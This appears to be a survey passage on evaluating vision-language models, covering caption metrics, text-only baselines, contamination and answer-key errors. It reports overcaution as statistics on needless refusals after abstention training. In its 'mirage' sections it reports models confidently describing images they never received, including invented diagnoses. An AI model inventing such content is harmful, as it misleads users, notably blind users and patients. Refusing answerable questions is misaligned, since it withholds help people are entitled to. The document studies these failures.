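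Researchers still use CHAIR on long descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models to describe each image in detail in up to 512 tokens. At that length, CHAIRs mostly reflects how much a model writes. If 5% of the objects a model mentions are invented, independently, a caption that mentions three objects has a 14% chance of including an invented one, and a caption that mentions 20 has a 64% chance. CHAIRi would be 5% in both cases.

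### Checking separate facts

VALOR-EVAL scores correctness and coverage together. GPT-4 extracts the facts from a caption, including colours, counts and positions, and matches them with a list that people made for the picture. A match can be exact or broader than the listed fact, such as "red clothes" for a red dress.

faithfulness = facts with an exact or broader match / all facts in the caption

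coverage = listed facts with an exact match / all listed facts

Qiu and colleagues chose 211 pictures to provoke mistakes, such as ones showing only one of two things that usually appear together. Their scores for one model's captions correlated with people's scores at 0.78 to 0.99. But the formula counts a true detail as an error if the annotators left it off their list, and long captions contain more such details.

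PoSh, a measure by Ananthram and colleagues, breaks both the caption and a reference into objects, their attributes and the relations between them. An open language model then answers questions about whether each piece of one text appears in the other. Tracking which attribute belongs to which object matters in crowded scenes. In one painting, for example, a man to the right of the central figure pours water. Unlike PoSh, CIDEr and five other measures gave a higher score to a description in which the central figure poured it than to one without that mistake.

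PoSh, a measure of caption quality that breaks captions into objects and attributes, was tested on DOCENT, a set of artworks from the US National Gallery of Art with expert descriptions written for accessibility, averaging 251 words. Art history students compared pairs of captions written by models. On overall quality, PoSh matched the students' judgments in 70.7% of pairs, against 68.0% for GPT-5 as a judge and 58.5% for SPICE, an older measure that also uses objects and attributes. The students found few mistakes in the captions but many omissions. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, covered only 50.1% of what the experts had described.

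### Asking people to choose

A tester can also show people two captions and ask which is better. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, first asked annotators to rate single captions from 1 to 5. Most captions got the main content right, and the annotators could not agree on exact marks, so Cheng and colleagues switched to pairs. They collected 6,522 choices between long captions by 14 models and human writers. Annotators were to favor precision and useful detail, apply strict penalties for invented objects, and choose against a noticeably overlong caption if the two were about equally good. Cheng and colleagues used the wins and losses to give each captioner a score s, where A beats B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A)).

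GPT-4o matched or outperformed the human writers. Most open models did much worse, including some that scored well on question-answering benchmarks. Common failures included misdescribing unusual scenes and misreading the time on a clock.

These choices can also be used to check the automatic measures. The table shows how often each measure's choice between two captions matched a person's (including ties), and how closely its ranking of the models matched the human ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. METEOR is an overlap measure that also accepts synonyms. The PoSh figures come from Ananthram and colleagues and the rest from Cheng and colleagues.

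| Measure | Same decision as a person | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | −0.57 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | −0.28 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| Longer caption wins | 58.5% | 0.71 |
| PoSh | 59.2% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge, no reference | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with reference | 62.7% | 0.94 |
| Another annotator | 68.3% | – |

CIDEr and CLIPScore, two of the best-known measures, ranked the models partly in reverse. *BEiTScore* (2026) points out that the human ratings used to validate caption measures mostly cover short captions and overall fit, so earlier success on them doesn't show that a measure can detect a wrong count, a negation or two people with swapped roles. Newer measures similar to CLIPScore may do better. *MSD-Score* (2026), which compares parts of the image with single words instead of using one vector for the whole image and one for the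 whole caption, reports agreeing with people's choices on CapArena at least as well as measures that use reference captions.

A judge model can have a high correlation and still judge single captions poorly. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on more than a third of the pairs, but its errors were spread fairly evenly across models, so they mostly cancelled out. METEOR's errors consistently favoured some models over others, and collecting more pairs does not cancel such errors. A judge's agreement with people also depends on the set-up. When Ananthram and colleagues ran GPT-4o as a judge on the same choices, it matched people on 55.4% of pairs. The later section on marking covers the reliability of judge models in general.

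Caption measures seem weakest at checking whether a caption matches the picture. *VELA* (2025), a measure for long captions, did better than individual human raters at predicting scores for descriptiveness and fluency, but worse on relevance to the image. The annotators for CapArena and DOCENT were all sighted, so agreement with them doesn't show that a description is useful to a blind person.

### How recent models score

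In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on DeCapBench, which scores the precision and recall of detailed captions fact by fact. They also compared the models' captions for 500 pictures. A judge model listed what each caption lacked or got wrong, and human annotators confirmed or rejected each item. The table gives the confirmed totals. VCap is their own captioning model, much smaller than the others.

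| Model | Precision | Recall | Average words | Confirmed errors | Confirmed omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 60.1% | 372 | 996 | 7,997 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 56.6% | 446 | 576 | 6,964 |
| Qwen3.5 (397B) | 78.2% | 56.2% | 351 | 593 | 9,749 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 77.7% | 57.0% | 497 | 442 | 4,289 |
| VCap | 86.4% | 60.9% | 1,511 | 494 | 4,137 |

Even the best models left out about 40% of the reference facts, and roughly one in seven of their statements was wrong under the benchmark's scoring. But the benchmark scores and the annotators' judgments ranked the models differently. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision and recall of the four general-purpose models, yet the annotators confirmed more errors in its captions than in any other model's and, on average, ranked it last of the five. Seed 2.0 Pro had the lowest precision but the fewest confirmed errors.

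The human comparison has its own bias. The five captions for a picture served as references for one another, so the judge model could list an omission only if another caption had mentioned the missing fact. It could therefore use a 1,511-word caption to find many omissions in the shorter ones, but could find few in the long caption itself. Mistakes in details that no other caption mentioned were probably harder to find too. Lu and colleagues also trained VCap with a reward that compares captions in much the same way. That reward agreed with the annotators on 61.1% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

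### Saying more, or saying only what is true

When a given model's captions cover more, they tend to be less accurate, because each additional statement could be wrong. Among the ten models Qiu and colleagues tested, Emu2 had the highest average faithfulness, 75.0%, and the lowest coverage, 8.1%. GPT-4V had the highest coverage, 28.0%, with a faithfulness of 54.6%. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone would put Emu2 first, even though it left out more than 90% of the listed facts.

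Training can change a model's balance between mistakes and omissions. When Ananthram and colleagues trained a model with PoSh as the reward, its captions had more mistakes than those of a conventionally trained version but many fewer omissions, and graduate students rated them slightly better overall. Blind readers might not share that preference. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they wanted coverage or correctness in automatic captions, so a single average of the two scores can't reflect every reader's preference.

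Training can improve both the factuality and the coverage of captions. VCap started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, and its training raised factuality on another benchmark, CapMAS, from 76.3% to 86.4% and coverage from 71.3% to 74.2%. When Lu and colleagues left correctness out of an earlier round of that training, factuality fell by more than five points while coverage barely changed.

Caption length complicates all these comparisons, and its effect varies by benchmark. On CapArena, always choosing the longer caption agreed with human judgments more often than CIDEr did. On DOCENT, the same rule was right only 38% of the time, and longer captions tended to contain more mistakes and were no better at covering the reference. To compare models fairly, testers therefore need to request captions of similar length, as Cheng and colleagues tried to do through their choice of prompts, or at least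 publish the average length beside separate scores for correctness and coverage. None of these scores includes listening time, which at 150 words a minute is ten minutes for VCap's average caption.

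## Testing reasoning, and checking that the question needs the image

A reasoning question usually has one right answer, so it is easier to mark than a caption. But a model can often find that answer without using the picture, so testers need a text-only baseline, which is the score the same model gets without the image.

### What the questions look like

Most reasoning benchmarks consist of exam-style questions with figures. The best known, *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023), has about 11,500 college-level questions in 30 subjects, taken from exams, quizzes and textbooks. The images include charts, maps, diagrams and chemical structures.

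Other benchmarks are narrower. CharXiv covers charts from scientific papers, and MathVista covers mathematics problems with pictures. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests spatial tasks such as counting the visible floors of a structure. *MME-CC* (2025) includes a puzzle in which the model is given one image with four questions and their answers, and must find the one wrong answer.

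In one MMMU question, the model must label five stages, lettered A to E, in a figure of a bacteriophage (a virus that attacks bacteria) infecting a cell. The first of the four options is "attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis", and the other three list the same stages in different orders. A student would look at what is happening at each letter and then find the option that matches all five.

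The question can be answered without the figure, because a virus must attach to a cell before entering it, and only the first option gives the stages in the order they happen. In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave the question to Llama-3-70B, a text-only model. It replied that it could not see the image and picked the first option, which is correct. If the figure had lettered the stages out of order, knowing the biology would not have been enough.

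Another MMMU question, printed by Yue and colleagues, does need its images. It asks which of several musical intervals is constructed incorrectly, and each option pairs an interval's name with a picture of it, so the model can't tell from the names alone which one is wrong.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes several ways a model can answer a question without using the image. The question may need only general knowledge, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?" Asking for the capital of the area highlighted on the map would make the image necessary. A question may also contain its own answer, such as "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Finally, the model may have seen the question during training, which the next section covers.

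### Comparing scores with and without the image

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

gain from the image = score with the image − score without it

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, with and without the images. It scored 76.0% with the images and 47.9% (829 questions) without them, a difference of 28.1 points.

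Some of the 47.9% comes from lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, for which random guessing scores 24.9%. On that basis, guessing accounts for about 25 of the 76 points, clues in the text and general knowledge for 23, and the images for 28. The standard version of MMMU-Pro has up to ten options and a chance level of 12.8%. If Asadi and colleagues used that version, guessing accounts for about 13 points, clues in the text and general knowledge for 35, and the images still for 28.

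The gain varies widely between benchmarks. The table gives results for GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model. They come from the 2024 study that introduced MMStar, a benchmark described below.

| Benchmark | Chance | Without image | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 8.5 |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | 23.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 12.8 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 24.2% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 13.2 |
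| MathVista | 17.9% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 19.3 |
| SEED (mostly everyday images) | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 43.2 |
| MMStar, at high resolution | 24.6% | 13.5% | 57.1% | 43.6 |

GPT-4V scored highest on ScienceQA, but most of that score did not depend on the images. Because the text-only score was already high, the images could have added at most 32 points, so a small gain does not prove that the model sees poorly.

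GPT-4V scored below chance on MMStar without images, probably because it sometimes declined to answer. Declining is the right response when there is no picture, but it lowers the baseline and so inflates the gain from adding images. Measured from chance, GPT-4V's gain is 32.5 points.

Random guessing can also be too weak a baseline. In the 2026 study of 3D reasoning, three models without the image answered "3" to every question on one task and "0" to every question on another. They scored 43% and 51%, because those answers were common in the key. A tester should therefore also report the score from always giving the most frequent answer. On a task about volume, one of the three models scored 11.8 points higher without the image than with it.

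The wording of the text-only prompt also affects scores. Testers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without saying so. In 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, GPT-5.1 scored higher when it wasn't told the image was missing, and in five it scored lower. Testers who tell the model to guess can therefore underestimate how much of a benchmark it can answer from the text.

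They summarise the problem with a "mirage score", the score without images divided by the score with them. GPT-5.1 scored 63% on MMMU-Pro by this measure, and four leading models each averaged between 70% and 80% across six benchmarks. These ratios include lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that scores 80% with the scans and guesses blindly without them would have a mirage score of about 63%.

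A text-only baseline can also hint at contamination. The MMStar study compares a vision-language model's score without images with the score of the language model inside it before any training on images:

leakage = max(0, score without the image − score of the original language model)

Sphinx-X-MoE, an open model, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images and 44.8% with them, a gain of only 1.2 points. The language model it was built on scored 25.7% without images, so the leakage is 17.9 points. Training on images might have taught Sphinx-X-MoE general exam skills, so leakage is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the model had seen the questions.

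### Building tests that need the image

MMStar draws on 22,401 questions from MMMU and five other benchmarks. Eight language models tried to answer them without the images, and removing the questions that more than two models answered correctly left 11,607. Three experts then chose 1,500 of these that needed the image, spread evenly over six areas, from general impressions of a scene to mathematics.

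MMStar's filter worked on the models of the time. The best of 22 language models scored 26.4% without the images, close to the 24.6% expected by chance. The questions also depend on fine detail in the images. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with high-resolution images and 46.1% with low-resolution ones.

The first of MMMU-Pro's three changes to MMMU was to remove questions that language models could often answer without the images. Yue, Zheng and colleagues gave four language models the questions without the images and had each model answer every question ten times. They dropped a question if at least three models got it right more than five times. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject.

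They then raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote new wrong options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people reviewed the results in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with a weak connection to their images, which left 1,730.

For the last change, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varied fonts and backgrounds, and took a photo or screenshot of it. The model receives only this picture and must read the question from it. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the model's scores on the ten-option version and this vision-only version.

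| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLaVA-OneVision-72B | VILA-1.5-40B | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, validation split | 69.1% | 68.3% | 56.8% | 51.9% | 22.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, four options | 64.7% | 63.7% | 52.3% | 46.8% | 24.9% |
| MMMU-Pro, ten options | 54.0% | 55.0% | 38.0% | 35.9% | 12.8% |
| MMMU-Pro, vision-only | 49.7% | 48.0% | 24.0% | 14.1% | 12.4% |

Official scores were 16.8 to 26.9 points lower than on MMMU. Removing the text-answerable questions lowered GPT-4o's score by only about 4 points. Adding more options lowered it by nearly 11, about half of which would be expected from the lower odds of guessing correctly. The rest probably reflects more tempting wrong answers. The vision-only version lowered scores most for some open models. VILA's score fell almost to chance, but that version tests reading text in a photograph as well as reasoning, and the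 score does not separate the two.

MMMU-Pro's makers used open models from 2024 to filter out questions that could be answered from the text alone, but Asadi and colleagues found that three stronger models from 2025 answered between 44.6% and 49.6% of the benchmark's questions without images. The newer models may have more knowledge, may exploit subtler patterns in the answer options, or may have been trained on the questions.

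Asadi and colleagues propose filtering the benchmark again for each comparison, by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image and scoring the models on the rest. On MMMU-Pro this left 428 questions. GPT-5.1's score fell from 76.0% to 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 81.0% to 72.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed, from 68.0% to 68.2%. GPT-5.1 had led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8 points on the full benchmark, but on the remaining questions it trailed by 1.1 points, or about five questions.

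The method also removes good questions. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions, so the filter would remove more than half of a benchmark even if the text gave nothing away. It actually removed 75%. The remaining questions are also those whose text points the models towards a wrong answer. On a microscopy benchmark with five options, the three models' scores fell from 61–69% to 15–23%, about what guessing would give. Asadi and colleagues therefore advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

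Other benchmarks start from the image. For *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new questions about 540 images. For the hardest version, it worked from the image alone, without the original text. Without the images, six open models got between 1% and 9% right. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses generated pictures that contradict common sense, so a model relying on what is usually true should answer wrongly. Five people checked the pictures and answers and removed questions that could be answered by logic alone.

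### Answers about images that are not there

When a model answers a question about a missing image, it often describes the image as well. Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage. It differs from an ordinary hallucination, in which the model adds a false detail to an image it was given.

Researchers measured how often models answer confidently when the image is missing, using 200 questions in 20 categories sent without pictures. GPT-5 judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed doubt. All the leading models they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered confidently more than 60% of the time on average. Adding the common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

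The invented details were specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of 98 people in a crowd. When asked to transcribe a handwritten note, it produced a reminder to check the date on the milk. Asadi and colleagues asked it 200 times to diagnose scans it had not received, and it named diseases much more often than it reported normal results. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma, which call for urgent treatment.

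Consumer apps detected the missing image more often than developer interfaces did, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed most of that advantage. If an upload fails unnoticed, a model could therefore confidently describe an image it never received, and a blind user would have no easy way to tell.

A fluent explanation also doesn't show that a model used the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written by experts. The result is weak evidence about medicine, but it shows how much a model can infer from the benchmark's wording alone.

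Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train models. Training minimises a loss, which is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image, and let H measure the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The best model that ignores images then has a higher loss than the best model that uses them by

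H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

which is the information the image adds once the question is known. For the bacteriophage question it is close to zero, so training on such questions hardly rewards looking. Training data also contains few or no examples with a missing or wrong image, so a model never learns what to do with one.

Their remedy adds such examples to the training data. They paired each training question with its own image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained models to abstain, or decline to answer, in the last three cases. Before this training, ten open models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of questions with a blank or wrong image. Afterwards, they did so for between 2.9% and 18.1%. The remaining mirages occurred mostly with wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

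The training also made models decline more questions they could have answered. For one model, the rate of these needless refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. That spread would make it hard to promise users a particular balance between invented answers and needless refusals.

A benchmark can pass the text-only check and still overstate how thoroughly models use the image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on yes-or-no questions about objects. Without images, all seven fell nearly to chance. But deleting 75% of the image vectors before they reached the language model lowered the accuracy of two of the models by only about 3 points.

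Lan and colleagues then replaced the object with something unrelated and left the rest of the scene alone. Every "yes" was now wrong, but six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. For example, a picture of a baseball field can lead a model to report a glove that is no longer there. When they gave the models no image and offered "unknown" as an answer, six of the seven models never chose it, and the other chose it 11% of the time.

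The same thing can happen in harder reasoning tasks. *BMMR* (2025) describes a model that was given the graph of one function and had to find the inflection points of another, where the curve starts bending the other way. The model ignored the graph, made up its own function and reasoned from that.

### Wrong and ambiguous answer keys

A model can also lose marks for a good answer. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) examined 282 responses by OpenAI's o1 to questions about several images. About 18% of the errors were answers that some annotators would have accepted.

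Making a benchmark harder can add such errors. Going from four options to ten adds six supposedly wrong options that could also be right, which is why MMMU-Pro needed rounds of human review. *JMMMU-Pro* (2025), a Japanese counterpart, converted open-ended questions to multiple-choice ones and had to correct wrong options that matched the right answer after rounding or because of ambiguity. It also found mistakes in the text or answer key of two existing questions.

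One safeguard is to calculate the answers. For its chart questions, *MME-CC* changes the data table behind each chart by a fixed rule, such as swapping two categories, and computes the correct values with a program. This works for charts, but not for a question about a political cartoon.

Errors in the answer key matter most for high-scoring models. A model that scores 89% on MMMU-Pro is marked wrong on about 190 questions. If 18% of those answers were defensible, as in the sample of o1's errors, correcting the key would raise the model's score by about 2 points, more than the gap between the best four models in Vals AI's latest results.

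### Scores in late 2026

| Model | MMMU-Pro score | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.64% | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.88% | Vals AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.31% | Vals AI |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.08% | Vals AI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 89% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | Artificial Analysis |

The Vals AI figures date from September 2026 and the Artificial Analysis figures from late November. The two companies give models different numbers of answer options, so the table can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5.1 above GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can also calculate their own figures differently. For example, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) averages scores from the ten-option and vision-only versions, as the benchmark's makers intended.

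The best models score almost too high for MMMU-Pro to separate them. Yue, Zheng and colleagues estimated that the strongest human experts would score 85.4% on the ten-option version, but this is a rough benchmark because they based it on people's results on the original MMMU instead of testing anyone again. Vals AI has archived its MMMU-Pro results. Chart-reading tests are approaching the same limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 88.7% on CharXiv's reasoning questions in December 2025.

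Developers now give more prominence to other tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists no MMMU-Pro score. It reports 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right control in a screenshot, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the model infers a rule from coloured grids. On ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar interactive environments, it scored 99.9%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. The two ARC-AGI tests measure abstract reasoning more than sight, and a tester can send the coloured grids as rows of numbers, with no image.

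Models that score well on exams and puzzles can still do poorly on tasks that require careful looking. In the recognition tests described earlier, leading models miscounted large groups and reflected objects, and misjudged distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0% on MMMU-Pro. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro vs Gemma 4 26B A4B*, a comparison by Roboflow, which sells image-recognition tools, it scored 93.8% at identifying objects, 52.7% at counting them and 33.7% at drawing boxes around them.

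## Choosing test questions that are the same for all and new to all

The top four models in Vals AI's MMMU-Pro results are less than two points apart. Their ranking is meaningful only if all four answered the same questions and none had been trained on those questions. Published scores rarely come with evidence of either.

### One benchmark name, several sets of questions

Most benchmarks come in parts. *MMBench* (2023), a general test of image understanding, has 40% of its questions in a development set with public answers and 60% in a test set with secret answers. Developers must send their model's answers to the MMBench server to get a test score. The public part is easier to use, and for some benchmarks it is the only option for outsiders. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) used the validation splits of two captioning sets, COCO and NoCaps, because the test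 answers were not public. MathVista has a "testmini" set of 1,000 questions for testers who want to avoid the cost of the full set. The three versions of MMMU-Pro described earlier all share one name.

Results tables often give only the benchmark's name, which leaves out all of this. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes software that saves the benchmark version with every score.

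The size of the difference depends on how the questions were divided. Splits of one collection can be close in difficulty. When Song and colleagues tested twelve models on samples from the training and test splits of ScienceQA, no model's two scores differed by more than 3.0 points. Gaps are larger when the smaller set is chosen by a rule.

Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, kept only questions whose pictures they could redraw to fit a different answer. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, picked 500 questions for translation from VizWiz, a dataset of photographs and questions from blind people, and balanced them by the visual skill each one needs. The table compares scores on the full and smaller sets, all in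 English. The 500-question scores come from a breakdown by language that appears to cover only the translated sample.

| Question set | Model | Full set | Smaller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar, 1,500 or 495 questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 32.9% | 37.8% |
| MMStar, 1,500 or 495 questions | Qwen2-VL | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes), 765 or 440 questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 49.0% | 52.0% |
| VizWiz validation split, all or 500 questions | Qwen2-VL | 61.9% | 68.6% |
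| VizWiz validation split, all or 500 questions | InternVL2.5 | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| VizWiz validation split, all or 500 questions | Phi-3.5 Vision | 59.0% | 51.0% |

Park and colleagues judged their smaller sets representative, but their filter seems to have favoured questions that suit LLaVA-1.5. The model scored 4.9 points higher on the 495 MMStar questions they kept than on the full set, whereas its score on a random sample of that size would usually be within about 2 points of its full score.

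On VizWiz, InternVL2.5 leads Qwen2-VL by 3.2 points on the full split but trails it by 8.4 points on the sample. Random variation in which 500 questions are drawn typically moves a score by about 2 points. Balancing the sample by skill, or some other change between the two runs, probably explains the rest of the reversal.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format that flags a benchmark result when published scores for the same model differ by more than 5% of the scale, and lists the settings that differ. It would flag the MMMU-Pro scores for GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Vals AI, which are six points apart. The safeguard is only partial, because it would not flag a four-point difference between two testers who used different questions.

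### What a model may have seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Training on the same dataset's training split, or on similar data from elsewhere, is a milder kind of exposure that is easy to confuse with contamination.

Song and colleagues measured the effect of contamination by mixing 1,340 ScienceQA test questions into the training data of LLaVA-1.5. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 61.4% to about 70%, and probably didn't rise further because the questions were a tiny part of the data. The gain was much larger when Park and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL on MMStar alone. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 99% after three passes.

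A developer who knowingly trains a model on the test questions and publishes the score is cheating. If a web crawl picked up the questions by accident, the developer is not cheating, but the score is no more trustworthy.

Using the training split is legitimate, since the makers of a dataset publish it for that purpose, but it can raise test scores. Adding 2,000 training questions from ScienceQA raised LLaVA-1.5's test accuracy by 2.9 points. Song and colleagues also trained the model with and without COCO's training captions, then had it fill in missing words in COCO's validation captions. It got 38.1% right with the training captions and 32.5% without. A model trained this way has learnt the dataset's subjects and style of answer, so a fair table would label its score if it appears beside a zero-shot score.

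Setting a limit on similar data is harder, because every general-purpose model has trained on something that resembles the test. *Are They the Same?* (2025) gives an idea of how much similar data can help. This benchmark tests whether a model can match the same object across images. About half its questions use established video datasets, which its makers call "in-domain", and the rest use videos they collected by hand from the internet. CoLVA-4B, the makers' own model, beat GPT-4o by 10.8 points on the in-domain questions but by only 3.2 points on the new videos. Training on similar data breaks no rule, but the 10.8-point lead overstates how far ahead CoLVA-4B would be on unfamiliar material.

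Real training collections can mix all three kinds of exposure. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) compared three open collections with 66 public benchmarks and found that between 2.15% and 3.05% of the training images also appeared in the benchmarks. When they retrained a small model on each collection without those images, its average score on 11 benchmarks fell by 2.7 to 3.7 points. Their own collection, also called FineVision, had an overlap of 1.02%, and removing the overlapping images lowered the score by 1.6 points.

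Some of that fall may come from losing practice rather than memorized answers, because a matching image can be paired with a different question. Wiedmann and colleagues say a match does not prove contamination and left the matching images in the collection they released.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) cites other estimates of overlap, from under 1% for a collection of Instagram pictures to 21.5%, the highest that CLIP's developers found for any of their test sets. It notes that the models' own developers have done most of these checks and often conclude that the effect is minimal.

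Developers also choose which benchmarks to check for overlap with their training data. The team behind *Flamingo* (2022), an early general-purpose model, removed training images that matched six benchmarks, including ImageNet and COCO. It did not check against VizWiz, because it ran that test only after training. Testing this late stops a team from adjusting its model to suit the test, but the test's photographs could still be in the training data.

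### VizWiz in the training data

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran nine open models on VizWiz in English and then on the 500 questions in 34 other languages. They also looked up whether each model had trained on VizWiz.

| Model | Trained on VizWiz | English | Translated | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | Yes | 75.6% | 16.9% | 58.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | Yes | 72.2% | 30.7% | 41.5 |
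| InternVL2.5 | No | 65.1% | 39.1% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | Unknown | 61.9% | 44.9% | 17.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | Unknown | 59.0% | 36.5% | 22.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | No | 54.8% | 40.8% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | Unknown | 52.9% | 29.6% | 23.3 |
| Idefics3 | No | 45.7% | 30.4% | 15.3 |
| Molmo | No | 40.2% | 28.6% | 11.6 |

MiniCPM-V and PaliGemma, the two models with VizWiz data in their pretraining, scored at least 7 points higher than the others in English. On the translated questions, MiniCPM-V came fifth and PaliGemma last. Their English scores probably reflect training on VizWiz more than a general ability to answer questions about blind people's photographs.

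Karamolegkou and colleagues also report a simpler cause, which is that the two models often ignored the instruction to answer in the question's language and replied in English. Replies are scored against reference answers in the question's language, so a correct English answer to a Greek question usually scores zero. PaliGemma's scores ranged from 1.2% in Māori to 41.2% in Dutch. The photographs were the same in every language, so most of that range must come from language and marking rather than vision.

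The two explanations overlap. If the VizWiz answers in the training data were in English, training on them could have taught the models to answer such questions in English. PaliGemma's developers had trained it to work in 35 languages, so its English answers do not come from a lack of training in other languages.

Translation errors lowered every model's score somewhat. Fluent speakers of seven of the languages checked 1,540 translated questions and answers and found errors in about 16%. Many involved brand names such as Dr Pepper, which the translation software had turned into ordinary words.

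The experiment therefore shows that the English lead did not carry over to other languages, but not how much of that lead came from exposure. A large drop in score on altered material is also weak evidence of exposure by itself. When the same team tested captions of culturally specific photographs, PaliGemma's score fell sharply, but so did the scores of LLaVA-1.6 and Molmo, neither of which had trained on VizWiz. New English questions about new photographs from blind people would be a cleaner test.

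Whether any of this is cheating depends on which split of the data the models were trained on. Karamolegkou and colleagues say that the pretraining mixture included VizWiz data, but they don't name the split. If it was the training split, the developers did nothing wrong, and the problem is any table that ranks these two models against zero-shot ones without noting this training.

### Methods for detecting contamination

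Anyone with the training data can search it for test images. Wiedmann and colleagues did this with an encoder that turns near-identical images into near-identical vectors, and counted two images as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.95.

Such matching can mislead when all the pictures in a field look alike. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) compared the scans in SLAKE, a medical benchmark, with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. One encoder flagged 19.8% of the scans and another flagged 4.2%. When the researchers looked at all 20 flagged scans beside their closest matches, they found at most one true duplicate. The others showed the same view of a different patient, and the models they tested were no better at answering questions about the flagged scans than about the others.

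Commercial developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders need methods that use only the model. One of these looks at the order of the questions. A model that trained on a benchmark file may have learnt which question follows which, and would then give the file a higher probability in its published order than in a random one. Xu and colleagues shuffled each benchmark 10,000 times and calculated

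p = (1 + number of shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one) / 10,001

A small p-value suggests that the model had already seen the test questions. For Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, the p-value was 0.0005, meaning only four shuffles did as well as the published order. This method needs the probabilities the model assigns to words, which many commercial services do not provide in full.

The test also gives false alarms. LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002 on PathVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, but BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no known training on medical questions, had a p-value of 0.0016. PathVQA groups its questions by source slide, which probably makes the published order more predictable for any model.

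Xu and colleagues used BLIP-2 as a control for two other popular methods, and both failed. One looks for questions that are much easier for one model than for others. The other checks whether the same questions are unusually easy for two models. CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had exactly the same 25 easiest questions on SLAKE, but BLIP-2 produced almost the same pattern, so the match was not strong evidence of shared training data.

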